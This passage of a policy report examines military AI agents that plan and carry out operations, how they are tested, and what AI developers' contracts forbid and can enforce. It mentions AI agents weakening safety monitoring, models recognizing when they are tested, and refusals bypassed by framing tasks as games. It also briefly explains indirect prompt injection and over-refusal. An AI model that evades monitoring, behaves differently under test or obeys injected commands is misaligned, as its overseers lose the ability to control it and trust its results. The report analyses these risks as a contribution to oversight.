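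Reviewers could also write down their own view before they see the agent's. For a bridge strike, an intelligence officer might note what is on the road and what could go wrong, then compare those notes with the agent's plan. Doing this for every plan would be too slow, but a staff could reserve it for plans that might kill civilians or that nobody could reverse.

Telling reviewers how well a system performed in tests should also help, if the information is accurate. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it had not. They were right to consider testing, but the label had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct, so the experiment also shows that a misleading claim about testing could sway careful people.

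A simulator can find faults that are hard to see in a written plan, such as two aircraft that need the same tanker or an attack that works only if the enemy stands still. There is little public evidence on how much this improves human review, but the IFPV trials showed that plans can look good against a passive enemy and fail against one that reacts. The reviewer should therefore see results for several kinds of opponent. The simulator also needs its own source of data. If it uses the same target file as the agent, and that file lists a school as a barracks, the simulator will repeat the error and count the strike as a success.

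An armed force could measure what share of bad plans its reviewers catch by planting some in their work during exercises. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers missed half of the planted plans, commanders would know that approval was a weak safeguard and could add time, people or automatic checks. Repeating the exercise after each software update would show whether reviewers were becoming less careful as the plans improved.

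## What would it take for an agent to carry out the order?

An officer who reviews a plan can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. At level C, an agent plans and executes a whole operation on one order, so the armed force has to settle in advance whatever the officer would have checked. Today's planning aids only produce a written plan. If the order is to keep enemy armor from crossing a river before dawn, a planning aid might propose sending six drones to the bridge. An agent carrying out the order would also have to launch the drones, notice when two are lost, send replacements, and decide what to do when the tanks turn toward another crossing.

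The closest public example is a demonstration that Scout AI (2026), an American startup, filmed in California. A commander gave its Fury software an objective in plain language. Fury wrote a plan, the commander approved it, and Fury then assigned tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others, chose the next actions itself, and finally assessed the damage. Because the commander approved the plan, this fell a little short of level C. The company says it kept a human in the loop "for supervision", but if Fury didn't need approval for each later action, the human was on the loop. The company chose which demonstration to show, and it did not say how many attempts failed or whether anyone tried to jam the vehicles.

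The US Army's recent trials kept people more involved. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes one at Fort Bragg in which soldiers planned the drones' routes and a person had to authorize the weapon on a counter-drone turret. In a two-week Army simulation, 13 soldiers operated a mixed force of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against a human-controlled opponent. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. But the study did not show a real brigade maneuvering autonomously. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tested four ground robots that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

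### Data and connections

An agent at level C needs to know where friendly units are, how much fuel and ammunition they have, and when someone last checked each target file. The Pentagon often keeps this information in systems that don't exchange data, as it did with the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has invested heavily in connecting its data, but mostly for use by people and older software. Network security rules are another obstacle because they govern which people may enter which network. An agent planning the bridge strike might need a weather report from one network and a secret target file from another. Scale AI wants new rules that give agents access to as much data as possible.

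Giving an agent wide access also gives an enemy more ways to manipulate it. Language models don't reliably distinguish information from instructions, so an enemy could hide a command in a web page, an email or an allied report that the agent will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A planning aid attacked this way gives bad advice, but an agent that can direct sensors or send orders could suppress a warning or move a unit to the wrong place. Scale AI therefore also recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, which is hard to reconcile with maximum access. One compromise is to let some agents read widely but not act, and have them pass on only facts in a fixed format, such as a position and a time. That would block most hidden commands, though a false position would still get through.

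The agent must also send commands in a form each machine accepts. According to Scout AI, Fury reads a vehicle's documentation and writes commands for its existing interface, so nobody has to change the flight software. If this works across many types of vehicle, connecting them will become much cheaper. Computer networks are even easier to control, because an agent's tools can act on them directly. Level C may therefore come first in cyber operations, where the Army already wants agents that can attack an adversary's systems.

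### Limits that software can check

A commander who gives an agent the river order might add limits: attack only armored vehicles within two kilometers of the river, use at most eight drones, stop at 6 a.m., and ask before destroying the bridge. Ordinary code outside the language model can enforce the distance, the number of drones and the time. It can restrict attacks to armored vehicles much less reliably, because that depends on recognition software that may mistake a tractor for a tank.

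The agent should not be able to change the code that enforces its limits, because it might weaken them, much as some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Scale AI proposes that an agent's freedom depend on the mission. Agents could have a lot of freedom when time is short, the task is narrow or the effects are mostly reversible. People would decide directly on attacks against individuals, operations in cities and actions that might escalate a war. Many ordinary operations, including the river order, fall between these groups, and Scale AI acknowledges that the boundary there is hard to set.

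### When the radio link fails

An enemy will try to jam the links between the agent, its commander and its weapons, and a drone that loses its link can't use a model in a remote data center. The alternative is to run the model on the device itself, which is called edge deployment. Whether it fits depends largely on its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which a small onboard computer can hold. A model with a trillion would take up about 500 gigabytes, which is too much for a small drone but possible for a command vehicle.

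Smaller models are usually weaker planners, and the simulated contest with four defenders showed that they may need tighter limits. A sensible design would have a large model write the plan while the link works and would give the small models on the drones only narrow tasks. Even this needs a lot of hardware. The Pentagon is already short of computing power, and Scale AI advises it to buy chips now for three or four years ahead.

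Jamming can also block an order to stop. If the drones fly home after ten minutes without contact, the enemy can defeat them with a jammer, but if they carry on, the commander can't call them off when refugees reach the bridge. Returning makes sense where civilians may arrive, while continuing may be reasonable against a warship far out at sea. A time limit on the agent's authority helps in both cases because it works without a radio. The commander also needs to know the last moment at which recall is possible, because a circling drone can turn back but a missile seconds from impact may not be able to.

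Investigators will need a record of who gave the order, what limits applied, which version of the model ran, what data it used and who gave any approvals. Scale AI recommends logging every message, decision and change of state during tests. It also warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, because a convincing explanation can hide an error or manipulation. Keeping a full record is harder in battle. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it carried, and if the enemy was jamming the link, the last minutes may be missing.

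### How many tests would be enough?

An armed force would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with the 95% confidence testers usually ask for, that an agent fails in fewer than one operation in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testing at 95% confidence means ruling out any failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to about 3,000 trials.

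| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 47 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 1,000 operations on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 74% for one that fails once in 10,000.

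Whether one failure in 1,000 is strict enough depends on what counts as a failure. At that rate, about 13 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran with Maven's help would have been failures. That would be an excellent record if the failures only wasted missiles, but a terrible one if they all hit schools. An armed force could reasonably accept missing one target in 100 but demand that fewer than one strike in 10,000 hit a protected site.

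Nobody asks a human staff to pass 3,000 trials. If a staff fails in one operation out of ten, about 30 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the agent does better under the same conditions. This is a fair argument for a lower standard when the alternative is a tired or overworked staff. But a fault in one agent could appear at the same time in every headquarters that uses it, whereas mistakes vary from one human staff to another.

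Running 3,000 trials is manageable for planning alone, taking about 500 hours at the MASH crew's pace of roughly ten minutes per tasking. Trials of execution will take far longer because they need vehicles, jammers and an opposing force. A simulator can run thousands of battles overnight, but these may not be independent. If 3,000 runs use only 30 different scenarios, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails in each, the testers have only 30 independent results and can rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

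### Why war makes testing harder

Test results apply only to the conditions tested. Scale AI describes a 2020 Pentagon trial of camera software that looked for intruders at military sites. The software was at least as accurate as human operators in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The testers recommended halving the guards by day and night but using all of them at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, when it might be best to switch the software off.

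An average score would have hidden that weakness. If 3,000 trials had produced no failures but only 150 of them had taken place at dusk, the results would have shown only that the failure rate at dusk was below about 2%. Testers can deal with this by running more trials in difficult conditions, but in a new war they often won't know which conditions are difficult.

The enemy will also look for the agent's weak points. An agent might fail once in 1,000 random trials because it falls for one unusual type of decoy. An enemy who discovers this can use that decoy every time, so the agent could fail far more often than it did in testing. Testers can pay a team to search for such weaknesses first, but the enemy may find ones the team missed.

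AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model may fail in different cases even if it is better on average. The force would have to repeat the trials before switching, or keep using the old model, which may have faults that the new one no longer has. Live trials cost much more to repeat than simulated ones. Recent models also often recognize when they are being tested, so a clean record in trials may overstate how well they would behave in a real operation.

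### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon's largest effort to build autonomous forces is Project Agincourt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, along with a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would speed up adoption of drones and robots in all the services, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Owen West and Max Strasiser run the project from the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems. Under the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that office also directs the missions and funding of an existing unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

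In a November 30 memo, West and Strasiser set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability, Vincent reported. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7.

Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorization in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that the president can create it under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, although its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. West and Strasiser write that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. If Congress refuses, the command might therefore be weaker but still go ahead.

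Most of the published plans are about buying many cheap unmanned systems and adapting them quickly. They do not mention a language model that turns an order into an operation. But a commander with thousands of drones will need software to coordinate them, so the project could create strong demand for level C agents.

In an October 19 letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They did not say when operational testing would begin. Competitions are a good way to show which of two systems is better, but both could still fail too often. Exercises are more realistic, but there are usually too few of them to reveal a rare failure.

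Combat is the most realistic test, and a long campaign could supply thousands of results. But failures may kill people, and the military can only tell which strikes went wrong if it investigates them carefully. More than nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still hasn't published its findings. Combat results also arrive after the force has started using the system, so they can't justify its first use.

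### The Pentagon's test offices

The Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment, according to the National Law Review. A Senate bill would give the new command its own authority for such testing. People who will use a system have good reason to want it to work, but they are also under pressure to field it quickly. Because of that pressure, the Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the office has shrunk.

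In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he expected the cut to save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. He later said of his wider reforms, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since soldiers can also die waiting for a useful weapon. But if a new weapon skips testing, some of the risk passes to the soldiers who use it and to civilians nearby.

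*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the cuts. The office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs finished testing or merged and the Pentagon canceled others. The office went from roughly three programs per civilian post to almost four. Its staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

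Two gaps matter especially for agents. The office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and its staff reported too little expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. It also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a Pentagon fast-track route for fielding prototypes. The auditors did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The office can still review major programs, but it would struggle to oversee thousands of trials of an agent and repeat them for each new model.

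Outsiders can no longer check much of the office's work either. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office moved its annual reports behind a login for holders of Pentagon access cards, although the law requires it to publish them online. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for detailed faults, but the Pentagon could still publish how many trials a system had and how many it failed.

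Congress may add some checks. The House committee's defense bill would set up a program to report and fix AI incidents and would also speed up the approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee's bill calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

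### Machines that already decide

Armed forces have let machines act within preset limits in missile defense for decades. Scale AI gives three American examples: Aegis, a combat system for warships; Patriot, which fires missiles from the ground; and Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships. Once people activate these systems, they can detect, classify and engage incoming threats faster than a chain of command could respond.

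These systems have a much easier task than an agent with the river order. A missile approaching a ship at high speed looks different on radar from most civilian objects, and it is usually clear that the crew wants to stop it. People also choose where and when to switch the system on. Even so, Patriot batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles over Iraq in 2003 and shot them down, killing three airmen.

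Commanders will accept decisions made by automatic defenses when the only alternative is to be hit. These systems don't write plans or interpret orders, so their record is little evidence of how a language model would perform. Relying on machine decisions is most likely to spread to drone defense, since a large swarm could overwhelm human operators.

### How soon could level C come?

The most confident forecasts come from people who sell the technology. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (War on the Rocks, April 2025) predicted that agents would take on the work of planners, logisticians and intelligence officers "in the next few years". Two of its three authors disclosed that they were Scale AI executives. In January 2026, Scale AI called it "entirely possible" that within a few years agents would take more consequential actions while people oversaw only the most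 important decisions. The company also argued that the main obstacles are now culture and organization, not technology.

Models are improving fast, and the Pentagon could change its data systems and security rules. But hidden commands, jamming and rare failures are also technical problems, and reorganizing the Pentagon won't solve them.

People who run military trials have been more cautious. In 2025 the head of the Air Force experiments said that none of the six companies' planning tools was ready for operational use. According to Military Times, two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will matter most when the Army has enough autonomous systems to change how a whole brigade fights. They imagine these systems scouting ahead of troops, jamming the enemy and carrying supplies. The Army is still testing many of these tasks separately. It plans to assess its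 minefield-breaching robots in early 2027 and wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles in the field by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

None of these people gives a date for level C. A narrow version, such as a few drones that hunt armored vehicles in an area without civilians, could plausibly reach some units within a year or two. Scout AI has already demonstrated most of the steps. An agent that runs a whole operation with aircraft, artillery and ground troops against an enemy who jams and deceives it is probably further away, though AI has often advanced faster than people expected. An armed force could field such an agent long before anyone had proved it reliable, especially if the force was losing a war or believed its enemy already had one.

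## What do AI developers forbid, and how can they enforce it?

An armed force that wants to field a level C agent, which carries out a whole operation on a single order, will probably need a language model from a private company. The company may forbid that use in its contract. Whether the ban works depends on what its wording covers and whether the company can tell when a customer breaks it.

### Anthropic's two bans

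Anthropic has looser rules for defense customers than for civilian ones. Its general usage policy forbids designing weapons, exploiting software vulnerabilities and watching people without their consent, among other things, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The ruling in that lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that by January 2026 the policy for defense customers allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The same policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

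Anthropic's chief executive explained the second ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before a Pentagon deadline to drop it. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical for national defense, but objected that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

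The complaint adds the technical reason that a language model draws each answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Anthropic also says it has never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. That is a good reason not to put Claude in charge of weapons, but it also means Anthropic has no failure rate to support its argument.

The public evidence from early 2026 mostly supports Amodei. No published trial had shown that a language model could run an operation reliably, and even the best tool in DASH-3 wrote some plans that were not viable. But his argument is about current technology, so it will weaken if models improve.

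The case for banning autonomous weapons is also weaker where people would do worse than the machine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who led the talks with Anthropic, gave the example of having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile when a human operator might be unable to make out the target, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Even an imperfect system could save lives in both cases, but they don't show that the system should be a language model, since Patriot and Aegis already do similar work with other software.

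The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether the company would have allowed its AI to be used to defend against a missile attack. Michael says the company's answer was essentially to call when the missile came, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*. Anthropic says its proposed wording always allowed missile defense, according to Albergotti (2026), *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

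A broader exception for defensive weapons would have been hard to write. Michael told Amodei in an email that the Pentagon makes no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). He has a point, because a Patriot battery protects troops but can also shoot down a friendly aircraft. A contract could avoid the problem by describing the target instead of the weapon, for example by allowing automatic fire only at incoming missiles and drones.

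### The any-lawful-use clause

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's own policy forbids. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put one in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, or by early July. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for such a clause in the fall of 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

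The main argument for the clause is that voters can replace a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. Michael compares AI to an aircraft, and says that Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it may fly the planes it buys. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

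That practical point is strong, because a commander can't halt an operation to consult a company's lawyers. According to Michael's sworn declaration, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a ban. A fixed rule that both sides understood beforehand would cause much less trouble.

The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Boeing doesn't choose where a plane flies, but it specifies how much weight the plane can safely carry, and Amodei presents his weapons ban as a similar safety limit. His ban on mass surveillance is more of a political judgment, since he argues that the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

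The clause also leaves less to elected lawmakers than its supporters suggest. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, so until Congress passes a stricter law, the clause lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits. But unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon at least answers to an elected president.

In February the Pentagon denied using AI for autonomous weapons, according to borzou (2026), in *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots*. A week later Michael said he needed a steady partner on autonomy "because someday it'll be real". These statements could both be true if the Pentagon meant current projects and Michael meant future ones. An any-lawful-use clause would cover both current and future projects.

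### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language published in the same post contains a much narrower prohibition. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

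This ban applies only where a law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require approval of each strike, so a Pentagon lawyer could conclude that the ban doesn't cover an autonomous weapon that has passed the required reviews. The word "independently" is also open to argument, since an agent that acts on a commander's order is arguably not acting independently.

OpenAI got more than an any-lawful-use clause. Its contract refers to the Pentagon's policies as well as the law, so a breach of the directive could give OpenAI grounds to end the agreement. The contract also requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before anyone uses AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system.

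The company says today's standards will continue to apply even if the government changes its laws or policies. The published text supports this best for the testing requirement, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. The ban on directing weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue a newer, looser policy applies. This could soon matter, because in June the White House ordered an update of the directive.

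Anthropic had objected to this kind of wording. According to The Decoder, earlier Pentagon drafts softened their commitments with phrases like "as appropriate", which officials later offered to remove. Amodei wrote to Michael that one proposal seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

OpenAI obtained firmer language on surveillance. A March 2 amendment bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The published terms include no equally direct sentence on weapons, such as a ban on using the system to select and attack targets unless a person approves each attack.

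Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned a week after the deal. She wrote that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" was a line that deserved more deliberation (Ma, 2026). If she meant that a human must authorize each attack, her line is stricter than either company's and would rule out a lethal operation at level C.

### Google, xAI and other suppliers

By late February, Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted use for all lawful purposes, including in some classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Michael said OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were willing to work under the Pentagon's standard terms. These accounts don't include the wording of the Google and xAI contracts, which may contain conditions like OpenAI's. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it gave OpenAI.

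The Pentagon announced more AI deals around May 1, with companies including Nvidia and SpaceX (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). If officials have followed Hegseth's order, any AI contracts that Microsoft and Amazon now sign with the Pentagon also contain the any-lawful-use clause, whatever the companies' general policies forbid. Both companies also host other developers' models on their clouds. Amazon's cloud, for example, carries Claude for defense customers through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model may have more technical control over its use than the developer does.

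Meta has less control over its Llama models because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Meta can put a ban in the license, but it can't filter requests or cut off a user who already has a copy. An armed force that disliked every supplier's terms could use an open-weight model, although it might have to accept a weaker one.

### What can a developer enforce?

In August 2026 the district court found that Anthropic's limits on defense use were "purely contractual". The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a defense network, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

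Anthropic supplied the evidence for this, and it had an interest in appearing powerless because the Pentagon had called it a potential saboteur. But the government offered nothing to rebut that evidence and backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The finding is therefore solid for Claude as the Pentagon used it in early 2026.

OpenAI says it has more control. The table compares OpenAI's account of its classified service with the court's findings and Anthropic's description of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers.

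| Means of enforcement | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Two bans | A ban that depends on law and policy | The developer has to find out about a breach |
| Trained refusals | Fewer than in the civilian version | OpenAI says it keeps its safety training | The model can't check what users tell it |
| Filters on requests | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything | OpenAI runs and updates them | A request may not show whether a person will approve the strike |
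| Cloud-only access | Anthropic can't see or stop use after delivery | Required | A data center can send orders to distant weapons |
| Developer's own staff | Anthropic only supplies the model and answers feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | A few people can't read every request |

A contract is the hardest of these to police, though it is the easiest to write. Anthropic once learned enough about an operation that an executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in it. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the question among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic. A developer that can't see how its model is used, and whose customer resents questions, may learn of a breach only from the news.

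Even then, its main remedy is to end the contract, which can't undo a strike. The government might also stop it from doing so. In February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national security needs, to make the company supply Claude without the bans.

Filters could act sooner, but they have the same problem with rare events as targeting software. Suppose a military sends a million requests and 100 of them break the terms. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt thousands of legitimate tasks, some of them urgent. If the filter only flagged requests for review, the developer's staff would have to read, on average, more than 100 of them to find each real breach.

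The Pentagon also distrusts the technical safeguards that could make a ban effective. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports Michael's view that Claude's constitution, the document of values Anthropic uses to train it, gives it built-in policy preferences, and that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons". In *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with such a model.

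The government showed the court no evidence that Claude deliberately gives bad engineering advice, which would be dangerous, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. An open refusal is a much smaller problem, because the user notices it and can turn to another tool. Developers could reduce the suspicion by listing everything they train a model to refuse. The Pentagon and the cloud companies, which already test each new Claude model before approving it, could check it against that list.

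### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on the weapon itself. Its agreement with the Pentagon covers only models in the cloud, so it is "confident" that the Pentagon can't use them to power such weapons. That argument holds for a drone that has to recognize and attack a target after losing its radio link.

But a planning agent can choose targets without running on board a drone. Suppose a commander orders an agent in a data center, built on an OpenAI model, to keep enemy armor from crossing a river before dawn. The agent studies drone video and radar tracks, decides to attack the fuel trucks, and sends six drones the coordinates of six parked trucks. Each drone has no OpenAI model on board and uses ordinary navigation software to fly to its target, where it explodes.

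CSIS would count the planning software in such a case as an autonomous weapon system. The software would also be fast enough for this use, because parked trucks allow far more time than the second or two that a small OpenAI model needed to reassign interceptors in the German simulation. Jamming would matter only until the drones received their coordinates.

Cloud-only access therefore doesn't rule out level C, but it does give OpenAI a place to run filters and a way to cut off service, which Anthropic lacked. Those filters would probably detect a request to assign drones to trucks. But the same request could come from a level B system, in which an officer reviews each strike before launch, and the filters may be unable to distinguish the two. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need access to the approval records as well as the prompts.

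OpenAI's staff might know more. The company says its cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but this doesn't seem to mean they approve each use, as a human in the loop does for a weapon. The published contract language gives them no power to stop an operation. Days after the deal, chief executive Sam Altman told employees they "don't get to weigh in" on particular strikes, according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. He was talking about military decisions in general, so OpenAI could still object to a breach of its terms. An engineer on site would have to judge whether they were seeing a military decision or a breach.

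### How often do models refuse?

A trained refusal is the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs, including on networks its developer can't see. In a well-documented case from 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the agency's suppliers to fix this. Anthropic says Claude Gov is less likely than the commercial version to refuse requests about military operations, threat analysis or classified documents. A refusal rate measured on the public Claude would therefore probably overstate the rate for the version on defense networks.

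Tests of public models suggest that refusals are easy to get around. In Vals AI's test with satellite images of Minab, OpenAI's three models marked the school only when the researchers presented the task as a game. If the models otherwise left it unmarked out of caution, rewording the request was enough to overcome that caution. But the test doesn't show how often the models refused, because a model can also leave a building unmarked after recognizing it as a school.

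The wargame studies also suggest that models rarely refuse military roles. Commercial models chose nuclear strikes in Payne's games and civilian targets in Drinkall's. The models may have been more willing because the crises were fictional, but a user could also try to get around a refusal by claiming that a real operation was an exercise.

A better test would give the version of the model that the military uses several hundred typical staff requests, from drafting a supply plan to launching a strike. It would count both the requests the model wrongly refused and those it should have refused but didn't. Wrong refusals could also lead to deaths, for example if a model refuses to plan a medical evacuation because the request mentions casualties.

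### Which levels do the bans cover?

This table shows how each set of published terms applies to the four levels of delegation, assuming the operation uses lethal force and is otherwise lawful.

| Level | Anthropic's defense terms | OpenAI's contract | Plain any-lawful-use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts plans | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: proposes weapons, and a person approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
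| C: carries out an operation on one order | Banned without human oversight; unclear if a person watches and can stop it | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | Allowed |
| D: acts with no specific order | As for level C, though harder to defend as human oversight | As for level C | Allowed |

The best-known bans do not cover drafting plans. Amodei lists operational planning among the ways the military already uses Claude, and he calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy. The bans also allow an agent to propose weapons if a person approves each strike. None of the published terms specifies how long that person must spend or what evidence they must see. An officer who approves a strike after a few seconds would meet both companies' terms, even if the agent had left a report of refugees out of its summary.

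The wording matters most at Level C. The complaint describes Anthropic's ban as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". If an officer follows the river operation on a screen and can call the drones back, the Pentagon could say that this is oversight and that humans are not "entirely" out of the loop. Anthropic could reply that nobody can oversee six attacks at once. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator can override it, so Anthropic's ban may cover fewer systems than the Pentagon's definition.

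Whether Anthropic's ban applies could change during an operation. If the enemy jams the link and the officer can no longer recall the drones, human oversight has ended and the ban would seem to apply, but by then neither Anthropic nor the officer can stop the drones. A ban that covered this case would have to apply before launch, for instance by forbidding the agent to send armed drones where the officer may lose contact with them.

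OpenAI's ban could be stricter or looser than Anthropic's at level C, depending on the Pentagon's next directive. If the directive required a person to approve each target, OpenAI's contract would forbid the river operation even with an officer watching. If it required only a review before the weapon enters service, the contract would probably allow the operation.

Cyber operations mostly fall outside both bans. Anthropic's defense terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and an agent can shut down an enemy's computers without killing anyone. OpenAI's ban applies to autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities. The agents that the Army wants for hacking adversaries could therefore reach level C without clearly breaking either company's published terms.

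### Does Anthropic also ban battlefield management?

Michael told CNBC on November 20, 2026, that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to a report reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026). If he is right, the table overstates what Anthropic allows. Battlefield management presumably includes choosing targets and assigning units to them, so a ban would exclude level B and some level A planning. It would also exclude much of what the Pentagon wants from AI. The Pentagon's published list of uses includes command and control, operational planning and weapons development, according to Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026).

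Michael probably did see such a phrase. In August he said he had read the ban on battlefield management in Anthropic's contract six months into his job, which would have been around November 2025. But by then Anthropic was negotiating new terms, and it agreed to drop every restriction except the two bans. Michael's department was the defendant and could have contested this, but the district court treated it as undisputed. The military also used Claude to speed up target analysis in the war with Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on battlefield management still being in force.

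His claim about weapons development is better supported. Anthropic's general policy forbids designing weapons, and a defense contractor that buys the ordinary commercial Claude has presumably agreed to that policy. Michael's complaint in November was partly about such contractors. The defense version of the policy may have been looser on this point, but the court does not mention weapons design among the activities that version permitted.

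But removing that ban would not have satisfied him, since he had said in March that he distrusted Claude's values and so didn't want contractors designing weapons with it. His November statement therefore seems to describe an older contract and Anthropic's civilian rules better than the terms the company offered in February. Either side could settle the question by publishing the full defense policy.

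## Did a developer's refusal stop military use?

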